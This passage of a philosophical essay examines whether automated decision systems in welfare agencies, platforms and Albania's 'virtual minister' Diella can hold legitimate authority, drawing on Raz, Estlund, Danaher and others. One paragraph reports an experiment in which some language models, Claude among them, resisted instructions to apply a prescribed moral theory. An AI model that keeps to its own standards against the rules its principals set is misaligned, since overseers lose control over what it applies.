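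It is unclear whether Raz also thought that people must believe an authority is legitimate before it can bind them. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, finds support for both answers in Raz's work and argues that each has a drawback. If belief is necessary, people who accept an authority are still acting on their own judgement, as Raz wanted, but anyone who wrongly distrusts a reliable program is not bound by it. Without this requirement, a reliable program could bind a person who had sensible grounds for distrusting it. Kirby thinks Raz needed the view that belief is unnecessary to explain how a government may promote what is truly good for citizens who have mistaken ideas about it.

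Placani raises another objection, which applies even if the claimant knows that she would do better by following the program and that this matters more than deciding for herself. Placani argues that this gives her a reason to act as if the program had legitimate authority, but not a reason to believe that it does. People often act on assumptions they do not believe, as scientists do with a working hypothesis.

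This part of the objection seems weak. If Raz is right about what makes an authority legitimate, then anyone who learns that an authority meets his conditions learns that it is legitimate. Star and Delmas read him this way, saying that the speed limit gives the driver a genuine reason, not just something the driver should treat as a reason. In any case, provisional acceptance does not require the claimant to believe anything about the agency's legitimacy.

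Placani's other two worries are more serious for automated systems. A person may have no way to compare the value of a better decision with the value of making it herself. And "right reason", the standard against which Raz measures improvement, may be too vague for anyone to tell whether an authority has improved matters. An agency can check a sample of debt files and count the mistakes. But when there is no agreed answer, as with how much care an older person should get, a claim that a program is 99% accurate means only that its decisions match the standard its designers chose 99% of the time. The dispute over whether the South Dakota judges made errors shows the same difficulty.

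### A habit of obeying

*Against Deference to Authority*, an article in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, attacks the pre-emption thesis using Raz's own test. It argues that people would probably get better results from an automatic but defeasible habit of obeying the state than from treating its directives as exclusionary. Someone with this habit would pay most official bills without thinking, but stop if something seemed wrong. The article argues that since Raz justifies authority by how well people do under it, he should not conclude that the law gives them any exclusionary reasons.

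Whether the habit works better than always deferring depends on how accurately people spot unusual cases. In the numerical example, suppose she uses her own judgement in 80% of unusual cases and, by mistake, in 5% of ordinary ones. She is then right about 96.5% of the time, compared with 95.1% if she always defers. But if she uses her own judgement in 20% of ordinary cases, she is right only 94.6% of the time, which is worse than always deferring. People may be quicker to suspect a bill than a refund, so claimants could easily mistake too many ordinary cases for unusual ones.

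A follower of Raz can also exclude some directives from the authority's scope. Raz distinguished clear mistakes from large ones with the example of a long sum. If someone adds up whole numbers and one decimal and gets a whole number, anyone can see the error without redoing the sum, though it may be tiny. Another total might be wrong by thousands and look normal. Raz left open whether clearly mistaken directives bind people. If they do not, the claimant could ignore a demand for more money than the agency had ever paid her, without having to investigate every plausible-looking demand.

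With that exception, she should do much the same thing in practice on either view. But if she refuses without good grounds, she fails in a duty on Raz's view, whereas on the other she drops a habit that usually serves her well.

### Authority as a relation between people

A driver may do better by always following a navigation app, but if she ignores it, she has not disobeyed anyone. This suggests that the normal justification thesis leaves something out, and the philosopher Stephen Darwall argues that it is accountability. On his view, as Star and Delmas explain it, having authority over someone means being in a position to make demands of her and hold her responsible for meeting them. If a man is standing on a woman's foot, she can demand that he move, and he owes her an answer if he doesn't. They can make and accept such demands only if each sees the other as a free and rational person.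 A program is not answerable to anyone in this way, however accurate it is.

Adams, in *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, builds on Raz but reaches a similar conclusion by analysing commands. A pedestrian who steps onto a crossing gives drivers a duty to stop. A traffic officer's order to stop does too, but it works because the drivers recognise that the officer intends to impose that duty on them. Adams contrasts this deference with mere reliance. Kant took a walk so regularly that his neighbours may have planned their day around it, but he was not telling them to do anything and need not have known about them. On this account, the claimant could rely on a program's figures as the neighbours relied on Kant, but she could not defer to the program as drivers defer to an officer.

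Adams also thinks that people who defer make themselves vulnerable, so he makes trustworthiness one of his conditions for genuine authority. The person giving the order knows that others are entrusting their interests to her. An agency, unlike its software, can know this about its claimants and can behave well or badly in response.

Not everyone accepts that authority needs such a relation. Star and Delmas side with Raz against what they consider Darwall's strongest criticism. They propose a minimal definition of practical authority as normative authority over what people do, as opposed to what they believe. This definition makes it easier to attribute authority to machines, but harder to explain why ignoring a tax demand differs in kind from ignoring a navigation app.

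Hershovitz (2011), in *The Role of Authority*, argues that Raz was wrong to look for a single function that all authorities serve. Authority belongs to roles such as parent, teacher and chef, and justifying it requires justifying the practices in which those roles exist. A cook follows the head chef's orders because that is how a restaurant kitchen works, even if another cook has better taste. On this view, high accuracy would not by itself make a program an authority, any more than good taste makes someone the head chef. One would have to ask whether letting software set people's debts is a good practice, including what the agency owes them when it gets a figure wrong.

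Posner seems to have had something similar in mind in a lecture at his university in April 2026. Speaking of evenly balanced cases, he said he wanted a person to "flip the coin" so that others could dispute the result, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. A human's coin toss would be no more accurate than a model's, so he presumably prefers a human because people can hold another person to account.

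### The agency's authority and the program's accuracy

The relational objections are much weaker if the authority belongs to the agency that uses the program. A red light has no intentions, but drivers who stop at it are deferring to the public body that installed it to make them stop. Similarly, the claimant can recognise from her letter that the agency intends to make her pay, and she can demand an explanation from its staff or take the agency to a tribunal.

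Any duty she has to pay the $3,000 depends on the agency's adopting that figure. If her neighbour ran a copy of the program on her records and got the same result, it would be equally accurate, but it would not oblige her to pay anyone. Her position would not change if the agency replaced the program with clerks who reached the same figure.

The program's accuracy still matters, because the agency has authority under Raz's test only if people do better by following its decisions. But the test applies to the accuracy of the agency's decisions as a whole, including any checks by staff. HMRC probably made its decisions less accurate by moving the payroll check to the end of its 2025 exercise, even if the travel data were as good as before. An agency can compare thousands of files and past appeals, so it is much better placed than any claimant to learn which cases its program handles badly. If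 it sent the unusual cases to officials who were right 85% of the time, its decisions would be right 97.6% of the time overall. Claimants could then defer to all of them without working out whether their own case was unusual. If an agency could do this cheaply but doesn't, it has a poor claim to deference in the unusual cases.

### Decisions that leave nothing to obey

The service conception is a theory about directives, so it fits commands better than decisions that change someone's position. Raz distinguished authority from justified force. He wrote that if he knocked out people with a dangerous disease and locked them up to protect the public, he might be justified, but he would not be exercising authority over them. The agency's deductions are somewhat like this, since they don't require the claimant to do anything. The normal justification thesis compares following a directive with following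 one's own reasons, so it doesn't apply when there is no directive.

The theory can still apply to the decisions she has left to make, such as whether to hide part of her wages to recover the money. But it cannot establish that the agency was entitled to make the deduction, or that a platform is entitled to close a user's account.

One could try to extend the theory, since Adams notes that authorities determine how others may act towards a person as well as what she must do herself. But accuracy would then be only part of the justification. A private collector who took money only from people who owed it would still need a right to collect it, and that right would have to come from something other than the collector's record of accuracy, perhaps legislation or the debtors' consent.

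Even when an output requires nothing of the claimant, it may work as a command to the agency's staff, and the theory then applies directly. A clerk has reason to pay people what they are due. She would usually do this best by following the program, but a claimant's payslips could be strong evidence that a case is unusual. Forbidding her to act on that evidence would be justified only if clerks misjudged such cases so often that their corrections did more harm than good, or if letting them decide cost too much. The Australian aged-care assessors worked under such a ban. The health department cited limited funds and consistency, but neither is evidence that older people got more suitable care than they would have if the assessors had been free to disagree.

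## Authorisation and public acceptance of unelected decision-makers

A public agency needs more than accuracy to have the right to decide what people owe. In a democracy, people usually expect that right to come from the voters. People often complain that nobody voted for the programs that make automated decisions.

### The objection from election

In its simplest form, the complaint is an argument with two premises.

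1. Someone may exercise power over other people only if those people elected him.
2. Nobody elected the benefits program.

If only elected decision-makers had legitimate power, the program's power over the claimant would be illegitimate, but so would that of nearly every official she might deal with. Nobody elected the clerk who answers the telephone or the members of the tribunal. Some American states elect their judges, but the federal government and most other countries appoint them. If the claimant rejected the program because it was unelected, she would have to reject the tribunal as well.

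A more careful version requires only that decision-makers have the right connection to elected officials. The second premise then becomes that the program lacks this connection, which is much less obvious.

Asking who elected a program is also slightly odd. Lazar (2024) notes in *Governing the Algorithmic City* that a relation between a person and a bot is still ultimately a relation between people, including those who design and deploy the bot, though he thinks generative AI may eventually change this. On that view, the agency's officials and perhaps the company that built the program need authorisation, because they are the ones with power over the claimant.

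### The German chain of legitimation

German constitutional law explains unusually precisely how unelected officials get their authority. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) explains that every exercise of state power should ideally have both substantive and personal legitimacy, and that both start with the people. For substantive legitimacy, voters elect a parliament, parliament passes a statute, and the official applies it. An official who interferes with someone's freedom or property needs a statute that explicitly allows it. For personal legitimacy, parliament puts a government in office, and that government consents to the official's appointment. Private bodies can sometimes exercise state power, but only with a specific justification, such as their superior expertise.

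The possibility of removal also connects unelected officials to voters. Voters can remove a government, and a department can discipline or dismiss its staff. Judges are a deliberate exception, because a government that could dismiss them for unwelcome rulings would control the people who review its decisions. They are still connected to voters by their appointment and the statutes they apply, which parliament can change.

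| Link to voters | Benefits clerk | Judge | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Has a duty to apply it | Has a duty to apply it | Applies it if the code matches the statute |
| Appointment | Gets her post from an agency under elected ministers | Usually gets office from a government, parliament or commission | Holds no office, though an official can approve its use |
| Removal | Can lose her job for bad work | Can lose office only for serious misconduct | Can be switched off, but has nothing to lose |

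A program with fixed rules can share the first link fairly well, and may follow the statute more closely than a clerk would. A language model is less certain to do so, because it may apply its own standards. In 2025 Engel and two colleagues gave four models several versions of the trolley problem, in which one person must die to save five others. All four models pulled a lever to divert the trolley towards the one person more often than human participants did. Only Anthropic's Claude was very reluctant to save the five by pushing a man off a bridge or giving up a patient who would otherwise have survived.

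The researchers then told the models which moral theory to follow. Google's Gemini adapted readily and Mistral adapted somewhat, but Meta's Llama barely changed, and the researchers had difficulty getting Claude to decide on utilitarian grounds. Companies have since replaced these models, and trolley problems have little to do with benefits. Still, the experiment illustrates how the first link could fail. Parliament could prescribe one standard while a model kept applying another from its training, and the agency might not notice.

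The second link is harder to establish for a machine. A person who accepts an office takes on its duties, and she can refuse an unlawful instruction or resign. An official can approve a program, but the program then becomes one of her tools, and she is the one who exercises the agency's authority.

An agency can switch off a program more easily than it can dismiss a clerk. But the threat of dismissal is useful mainly because it gives the clerk a reason to be careful. When a program makes mistakes, somebody else has to face the consequences. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of accountability as part of governing, and concludes that some decisions must stay with people who can answer for them, however capable the software becomes.

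The claimant's program therefore does not need its own place in the chain, as long as a statute allows its use and an official is responsible for it. But the chain could be formally complete even if someone outside it made the important choices. Engel worries that as governments rely more on commercial models to prepare rules, some legislative power will pass to the companies that build the models, most of which are American or Chinese.

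### Consent and public reason

Some people think legitimacy can come from sources other than voters. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) examines several possible grounds for it. Like Lazar, Stone and Mittelstadt separate the question of who may decide from the question of how well anyone would do it. If you invest well and your friend wastes her money, you would manage her finances better than she does, but that does not entitle you to take them over.

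The example persuades partly because people have a right to run their own finances, even badly. Nobody has a similar right to decide their own debt to the state, so someone else has to decide how much the claimant owes. The example is still useful in her case, because being good at deciding what people owe does not make anyone the person who should decide it.

Consent would settle who may decide if people gave it freely and knew what they were agreeing to. The builder and the supplier who choose an AI arbitrator come close to this, but the claimant may not have known that a program was involved, and no other agency offers the same benefit. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that poorer people generally have fewer alternatives, so a system that relied on consent would be illegitimate most often for them. They think consent can work where the stakes are low and people can reasonably walk away.

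Another possible ground for legitimacy is public reason, an idea associated with the American philosopher John Rawls. Rawls held that power is legitimate if it follows a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject, and that the justification of those essentials may not depend on a particular religion or philosophy. Public reason can support equal basic rights and the rule of law, but Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that it can settle the detailed choices in designing a decision system.

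One such choice is how readily a program should report an overpayment. In an invented example, 1,000 of an agency's claimants have been overpaid. On a sensitive setting, the program finds 900 of them and wrongly bills 2,000 other people. On a cautious setting, it finds 600 and wrongly bills 300. The sensitive setting finds 300 more overpayments but wrongly bills 1,700 more people, or about 5.7 for each extra overpayment. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that is acceptable, depending on how they weigh public money against the harm of a false debt, but someone has to choose, and it may be an engineer at the company that supplied the program.

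### What a legislature has to authorise

Stone and Mittelstadt prefer democratic authorisation because it can work even when people still disagree. In their view, the main objection to power is that it lets some people decide for others who are supposed to be their equals. Democracy addresses this by giving each citizen equal influence over how all are governed. In the 2024 version of their paper, they were cautiously optimistic about applying this to automated decisions. In the journal version, *Legitimate power, illegitimate automation* (2025), they describe democratic authorisation as more promising and more widely applicable than consent or public reason.

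Stone and Mittelstadt argue that representatives can authorise a decision system on voters' behalf, without a public vote on the software, if the voters choose them in fair elections, know what they propose to do, and can contest what they decide. The representatives do not have to understand every technical detail. Legislatures already authorise insurance companies by setting capital requirements and banning discrimination, and let insurers set each customer's premium. They could similarly decide who may use a decision system and within what limits, and leave the engineering to experts.

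The sensitivity of the overpayment program is on the border between these two tasks, because it looks like a technical setting but determines how many innocent people are billed. A statute that merely lets the agency use computer programs doesn't settle this. The legislature could cap the rate of wrongful bills, or require a minister to choose the setting and publish it. Without some such measure, voters would have authorised the use of software but have no influence over what it does to people.

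Real democracies do not give everyone equal influence, and people on low incomes probably have less than most. Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as a matter of degree, so an imperfect legislature can still confer some legitimacy. Their view seems right, but it means democratic authorisation is weakest for some of the people who depend most on benefits administered by automated systems.

### Knowing better and being in charge

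The philosopher David Estlund made a well-known earlier point similar to Stone and Mittelstadt's about the friend in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He imagines an expert who claims the right to rule because he knows best, and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund accepts that some people know more about politics than others. But people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are, and he thinks political power needs a justification that all reasonable points of view could accept.

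Estlund defends democracy partly because it tends to produce better results than chance. If only fairness mattered, a society could settle its laws by tossing a coin. He also allows that someone can have authority over people who never agreed to it. If a flight attendant asks a passenger to help the injured after a crash, Estlund thinks she has authority over him even if he refuses to accept it, because refusing would be wrong. An agency might argue that it would be equally wrong to refuse an accurate program, but the claimant's case is not an emergency, and an agency that has months to act has time to get proper authorisation.

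Thomas Christiano, in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), gives equality a larger role. He observes that people disagree about justice and that each person's judgement tends to favour her own interests and background. If one group decided for everyone, its biases would shape the institutions everyone lives under. Equal votes let people see that their society treats them as equals. Someone who overrides a democratic decision because she thinks she knows better puts her own judgement above everyone else's. However, Christiano thinks democratic authority ends when a majority denies people this equality, for instance by taking away a minority's vote.

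This objection would apply to officials who installed an accurate program against the legislature's wishes. If a democratic legislature chose this way of settling disputes about debts, the objection also gives the claimant a reason, independent of the program's accuracy, to wait for the tribunal. That reason is weaker if the legislature never considered automation. She can insist that the figure is wrong without putting herself above anyone, because her payslips are evidence about her wages rather than a personal view of justice.

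In *Legitimacy* (2019), Arthur Applbaum argues that people can be both governed and free only if their government is itself a free agent, made up of its citizens and able to consider reasons, form a will and act on it. A government that cannot govern itself has no right to govern others. A program could not be such a free agent, however consistent it was, because the people under its power would not be part of it, though it could still serve a government that met Applbaum's condition.

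Applbaum's argument may be more useful as a warning about the government than as an objection to the software. The head of the Australian department had decided to pause the automated cancellations of job seekers' payments, but the department's system kept cancelling them.

Applbaum also argued in 2010 that a legitimate government has the moral power to change people's rights and duties, but that this power does not always create a duty to obey. His account therefore covers the agency's deductions better than Raz's does, because a deduction gives the claimant no order to obey.

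### The case for judging by results

The philosopher Richard Arneson argues that democracy has no special claim to rule apart from its results. He reasons that casting a vote is a small exercise of power over other people, so voters need a justification for their power just as experts do. For Arneson, that justification must be that the arrangement produces better results than any feasible alternative.

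Suppose an agency decides 100,000 cases a year, and clerks get 5% of them wrong while a program gets 1% wrong. Keeping the clerks for the sake of everyone's equal standing would mean 4,000 extra mistakes a year, which would be hard to justify to the people who suffered from them. Engin and colleagues, who care a great deal about legitimacy, also think a state fails the public if it declines to use a system that would materially improve people's lives.

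A legislature can usually avoid this choice by authorising the better program. The two views conflict if it refuses, or if officials do not ask. Someone who cares only about results still has good reason to oppose a general practice of letting officials install the program anyway, though Arneson's argument might seem to allow it. The officials would be judging whether the program was better, and they have budgets to protect. In most real cases, then, both sides could agree that the agency should get permission first.

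Good results can excuse the use of power without making it legitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of laws against murder in apartheid South Africa. The regime had no right to rule, but it was better that somebody enforced those laws. An agency that used an accurate program without authority could be in a similar but less serious position. It might be better for a claimant to pay what she owed, but she would still have a complaint about who made the decision.

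### Platforms without voters

Social media companies make far more automated decisions than most governments do, and their users do not elect them. In 2009 Facebook began letting users vote on changes to its policies, and it promised to follow the result if 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 roughly 670,000 people voted on a proposal to end these votes, and a large majority opposed it. Turnout was less than 1% of users, so the company ended the votes.

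Companies have since borrowed more from courts than from parliaments. Meta, which owns Facebook, set up an Oversight Board that hears appeals about content and publishes reasoned opinions. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, thinks procedures like these can make moderation less arbitrary. But they can legitimate only how a platform uses its power, not its right to hold that power. If the board restores a user's post, she has good reason to be pleased with the board, but neither she nor anyone who represents her gave Meta control over what she can say on Facebook.

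The argument that users authorised an automated system's decisions by agreeing to the terms of service has some force for a hobby forum that a user could easily leave. It is much weaker for a seller whose customers are all on one marketplace, or for a driver who would lose his income if Uber deactivated his account.

Abiri proposes three ways to bring private AI power under public law. Institutions that a society already regards as authoritative should help make the important rules. Companies should explain those rules in a form that local people recognise. People should be able to get an impartial review of a decision and a real remedy if it was wrong. The first proposal does most to answer the objection that the company is unelected, because it gives people outside the company a say in the rules. It is also the most difficult, because no single legislature represents all of a global platform's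 users. Each country could authorise and limit the platform's power over its own residents, as the EU has begun to do, but the company might then have to apply different rules to two people in the same conversation.

By "legitimacy" Abiri means perceived legitimacy, which a company could improve by persuading people, whether or not it had any right to decide.

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, Albania seemed to put an AI system inside its government. According to Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, the national information agency had built a chatbot called Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and the government later gave it ministerial rank. Its stated purpose was to fight corruption in public procurement. The "virtual minister" appeared in two presidential decrees, one appointing the prime minister and the other his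 cabinet.

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down those provisions, arguing that the president had created a new kind of ministry and given the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or statute. A majority of the court rejected the request on 8 October 2026. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reproduces the court's announcement, in which the judges said that using a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers.

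Albania's Constitutional Court found that it could not review the decrees under any of the three procedures it considered. The provisions affected the prime minister individually and laid down no general rules, so the court could not examine them as legislation. The members of parliament were not a party to any conflict of powers between state bodies. The court could not review a minister's eligibility because Diella was not a constitutional office-holder. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports that the decrees therefore remain in force.

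The court published its full reasons on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the judges described Diella as an AI program that processes data in public tenders and has no legal capacity, not as a minister or a ministry. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck down the provisions as unconstitutional. Aleksi's report for the public broadcaster, *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), adds that the court considered that the prime minister had the power to create the platform and that Diella exercises no public functions.

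The judgment should help a company that loses a tender. If Diella has no powers of its own, only an official or body with legal authority over the contract can award it, and the company can demand to know who did. If officials accepted whatever Diella recommended, one of them or their institution would still have legally made the award, but perhaps without anyone having thought about it.

The ruling is less satisfactory as an answer to the objection that Diella is unelected. Constitutions restrict who can be a minister partly so that voters and their representatives can control who governs them. The majority held that these rules did not apply to Diella because it was not really a minister, which let the government keep the title without meeting the requirements. Legally, the prime minister has to answer for the system.

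People also remain responsible for Diella's integrity. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (September 2026) reported that the agency that developed Diella was under investigation over an alleged bid-rigging scheme. The allegations do not concern Diella's own outputs, but a program's inability to take bribes is of limited use if the people who choose its data and criteria can be bribed.

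### What people think of machine decisions

An agency might hope to avoid these arguments by asking people whether they accept its program, but early research suggested that they often would not. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became reluctant to rely on it, even when it had done better than a human forecaster, a reaction researchers call algorithm aversion. According to Engel's summary, later work found that attitudes depend heavily on context.

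In two experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked members of the public to read about legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge and rate how fair they were. Participants generally rated the human proceedings as fairer. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing or gave a decision that people could interpret, and in some versions participants rated an AI proceeding as no less fair than a human one. The gap seemed to stem more from doubts about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness than from a feeling that a machine could not listen to the parties. If so, opinions may have shifted since 2022 as language models have improved.

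*Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) compared a human deciding alone, a machine deciding alone and two mixtures of both in predictive policing, school admissions and the relocation of refugees. Participants rated machine predictions with a high degree of human involvement as the fairest and full automation as the least fair. Here too, beliefs about accuracy explained part of the difference. Participants could take the human involvement for granted because the researchers had described it to them, whereas a claimant who reads that an officer checked her file cannot be sure that this happened.

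In *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap* (2026), Henning and Langenbach found that giving reasons made both human and automated public decisions seem fairer. Reasons that dealt with the individual's own case largely closed the gap in perceived fairness between the two. This is encouraging for an agency that gives people real explanations, but also a little worrying, because a language model can write a fluent, personal explanation for almost any figure, including a wrong one.

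All three studies mainly measured how fair people thought an imagined procedure was, which is different from whether they would comply with a decision or appeal against it. The claimant might think the program unfair but pay because she has no choice, or think it fair in general but appeal because it got her wages wrong.

Engel and two colleagues measured behaviour in an experiment on taxation, though it involved no machines. Participants, mostly students, earned money through a tedious task and owed 30% of it in tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. By default, the recipient was chosen at random, but participants could pay a little to switch to a system in which their votes counted. In one version the most popular organisation got everything, in another the top three got a share, and in the third each organisation's share grew with its votes. The more influence participants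 had, the more they would pay for it and the more faithfully they paid the tax.

Most participants also believed, correctly, that other people would vote for organisations the participants themselves found acceptable. The researchers concluded that participants valued influence mainly as a way to get the results they wanted, rather than for the sake of democratic participation. If benefit claimants are similar, many of them may care less about who authorised the program than about whether it pays them the right amount. Christiano could still be right that they are entitled to an equal say, because this would be a finding only about their motives.

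### Acceptance and the right to decide

Social scientists often use "legitimacy" to mean perceived legitimacy, following the sociologist Max Weber. Applbaum complained in 2004 that many of Weber's readers had lost sight of the difference between perceived legitimacy and the right to rule. Someone who calls police use of facial recognition illegitimate means that the police have no right to use it, whether or not the public accepts it.

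People can hold mistaken beliefs for ordinary reasons. Stone and Mittelstadt note that the public thought well of Volkswagen and Enron until their misconduct came out. They expect such mistakes to be especially common with automated systems, because people get used to services they rely on every day, computers seem objective, and companies often keep the details secret. Governments can also influence public opinion directly, and Engel observes that AI makes personalised persuasion easier. If an agency produced acceptance in this way, that acceptance would be poor evidence that the agency deserved it.

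Compliance is even weaker evidence of legitimate authority. Many Australians paid debts claimed under Robodebt, but the scheme was unlawful throughout, and their payments did not give the government a right to the money. Some presumably believed the letters, while others may have been afraid or too tired to argue.

A decision-maker can be unpopular and still have the right to decide. A court that protects a hated minority may lose public support by doing its job well, and algorithm aversion suggests that people will sometimes reject an automated system that would have treated them better.

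Public attitudes still matter in practice, since the fear of losing public support can push an institution to reform when nothing else does. They may also matter in principle for the decisions that Cyr calls existential, where a community wants a human to decide even if a machine would be more accurate. If most voters feel this way about cutting off someone's income, their legislature can require an official to make that decision. The agency would then have to comply, even if claimants later said in a survey that they were happy with the program.

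## Decisions whose reasons nobody can see

The claimant's letter gives no reason for the $3,000 bill. A legislature may have authorised the program, and an official may be responsible for it. But if nobody can find out why the program billed her, she will struggle to contest the bill, and voters cannot tell whether the agency is doing what the legislature authorised. This problem is called opacity. The people affected by a system's output, and sometimes everyone, cannot learn why the system produced it.

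### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

Some systems are opaque because the people who understand them keep them secret. American courts have used a program called COMPAS in deciding whether to detain defendants before trial, but the company that owns it does not disclose how it works (Lazar 2022, *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*). Governments keep secrets too. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron 2020) describes the No Fly List, for which American officials used crude software that could not tell similar names apart. Thousands of people were flagged, including military veterans and toddlers, and the government would not tell travellers whether they were on the list.

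Other systems are opaque because the people who need to understand them lack the training. Even if the agency published all of its program's code, the claimant would not understand the decision any better unless she could read code, and the tribunal's members might not be able to read it either.

Opacity can also come from a model's complexity. A system that learns from data may combine millions or billions of numerical weights, few of which correspond to anything a person would recognise as a reason. Its designers can measure how often it is right but may not be able to explain why it gave a particular answer.

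A court can order disclosure, and an expert can explain code to a tribunal, but neither helps much if nobody can follow the model. An agency may have to choose a simpler model to avoid that problem. If the program used in the claimant's case just compares her benefit record with wage data and applies fixed rules, the agency has no technical excuse for failing to explain the result.

### Home care in Arkansas

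Until 2016, nurses visited disabled people in Arkansas and assessed how much help they needed at home. Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, paid for the help. That year the state's Department of Human Services, hoping to save money, started using an algorithm that a software company had built for it. A nurse still asked each person a list of questions, but the software used the answers to put the person in a category with a set number of hours of help.

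The change left nearly half of the recipients worse off, according to Calo and Citron. One of them was the amputee whose record showed "no foot problems". Some severely disabled people spent hours alone without access to food, medicine or a toilet. Colin Lecher reported for The Verge in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of help a week to 32.

Several recipients sued. In federal court in October 2016, agency officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked. The algorithm's designers and the software vendor could not or would not explain it either. Under cross-examination, the agency and its partners conceded that they had missed errors that the recipients' side had found, and that they often lacked the expertise to find them. Calo and Citron write that a federal court then barred the agency from using the system. In the state courts, the Arkansas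 Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the new method in November 2017, and a trial judge struck down the method in May 2018 because the agency had not properly notified the public before adopting it.

Since the software applied fixed rules, anyone with the rules and a completed form could in principle have worked out the result by hand. The system was opaque mainly because the officials using it did not understand it. That also made its mistakes hard to correct. An official who does not know why a man's hours were cut cannot tell whether the cut was right or explain it to anyone reviewing the decision.

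American legislatures delegate power to agencies largely because agencies have expertise that legislators lack. Calo and Citron conclude that an agency undermines this justification when it relies on a program it does not understand, and they ask why a legislature wouldn't just hire the software company itself. The Arkansas agency may have had plenty of expertise in other areas, but it had given up the expertise it needed to decide how much help Dobbs should get.

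### From opacity to illegitimacy

*The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) presents the best-known philosophical argument that opacity threatens legitimacy. Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. He modelled his argument on Estlund's objection to rule by experts.

1. A public decision procedure is legitimate only if people can participate in it and comprehend it.
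2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems leaves less room for participation and comprehension.
3. Therefore, this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher argues that legitimacy requires comprehension by appealing to the widely shared idea that power over people needs a justification they can understand. He thinks that respecting citizens as equals means letting them examine and criticise the factors that software relies on, though not every detail. A rough understanding would therefore not be enough for him, such as knowing only that a tax agency's software chooses whom to audit by looking for likely tax evaders.

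Danaher gives three reasons why algorithms make decisions harder to understand: companies and governments protect their secrets, some models learn their own rules, and programmers build new programs on top of old ones until hardly anyone can follow the whole. The change can be gradual and even welcome. Amazon's warehouse software puts each item wherever there is a free shelf, so unrelated products end up side by side. The workers know why this is efficient, but they cannot find anything without the software. Danaher fears that people could come to depend on algorithms in the same way for public decisions.

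He does not conclude that governments should give up these systems, since they may be more accurate than officials and perhaps less biased. Chomanski (2022) is more favourable to them. He proposes that legitimacy comes in degrees, and that people's inability to understand a decision counts against its legitimacy but does not necessarily remove it entirely. On this view, a government must justify using an opaque system.

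Chomanski doubts that publishing the code would be enough. He imagines a city that has to consult its residents before changing a law and holds the meeting in a place they can reach only by helicopter. Published code is similarly inaccessible to people without the training to read it. Poorer people are less likely to be able to afford that training, even though governments often use these automated systems on them.

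But he also argues that accuracy can make up for opacity. In his main example, a queen judges criminal cases with the usual human biases. She becomes more accurate by consulting a sage who never gives reasons, and more accurate still by deferring to the sage whenever they disagree. He compares this with a queen who develops an equally accurate instinct that she cannot put into words. He thinks that people who would welcome her instinct should also welcome the sage.

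The example leaves out appeals. The sage's being right 96% of the time is a good reason to prefer her to the queen, but it doesn't help people in the other 4% of cases show that she was wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency makes 1,000 decisions and gets 40 wrong, and that a tribunal decides every appeal correctly. If the agency gives no reasons, 10% of people appeal, more or less at random. If it gives reasons, three quarters of the people with wrong decisions spot the mistake and appeal, and 5% of everyone else appeals too.

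| | No reasons given | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions appealed | 4 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Correct decisions appealed | 96 of 960 | 48 of 960 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 4% | 38% |
| Mistakes left uncorrected | 36 | 10 |

The program is equally accurate in both columns, but far more of its mistakes go uncorrected when nobody knows its reasons. The judges' argument for provisional obedience depends on a procedure that corrects bad decisions, so not knowing a program's reasons can weaken that argument even if the program rarely makes mistakes.

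Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, also thinks the harm lies in what opacity leads to. He argues against Danaher that opacity makes government illegitimate only because it results in violations of the public's rights and of duties owed to the public. The right to contest a decision seems a good example of such a right. Volkov adds that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to such duties in the relevant sense, so critics of algocracy need a different argument. This may be true of an imagined state governed by software, but the claimant's agency has duties to her whatever tools it uses.

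### What the community must be able to check

Lazar thinks an agency owes an explanation primarily to the whole political community, not to the person affected as many people assume, because the community authorises the agency's power. Under his publicity requirement, reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine whether those in power are using it legitimately and with proper authority.

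Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 1,000 residents at random as litter constables, notifies them privately and keeps no record. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter. The town did choose this constable, but nobody can verify it, and he concludes that the attempt to give the constables authority has failed. He compares authorising secret power to consenting to something without knowing what it is.

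An agency can meet the requirement without explaining every decision, as long as it could explain its decisions if asked. Lazar wants it to be able to show which rules and data the system used, whether it treated similar people alike, whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed the result, and who authorised its use. He thinks this is technically feasible even for many complex systems.

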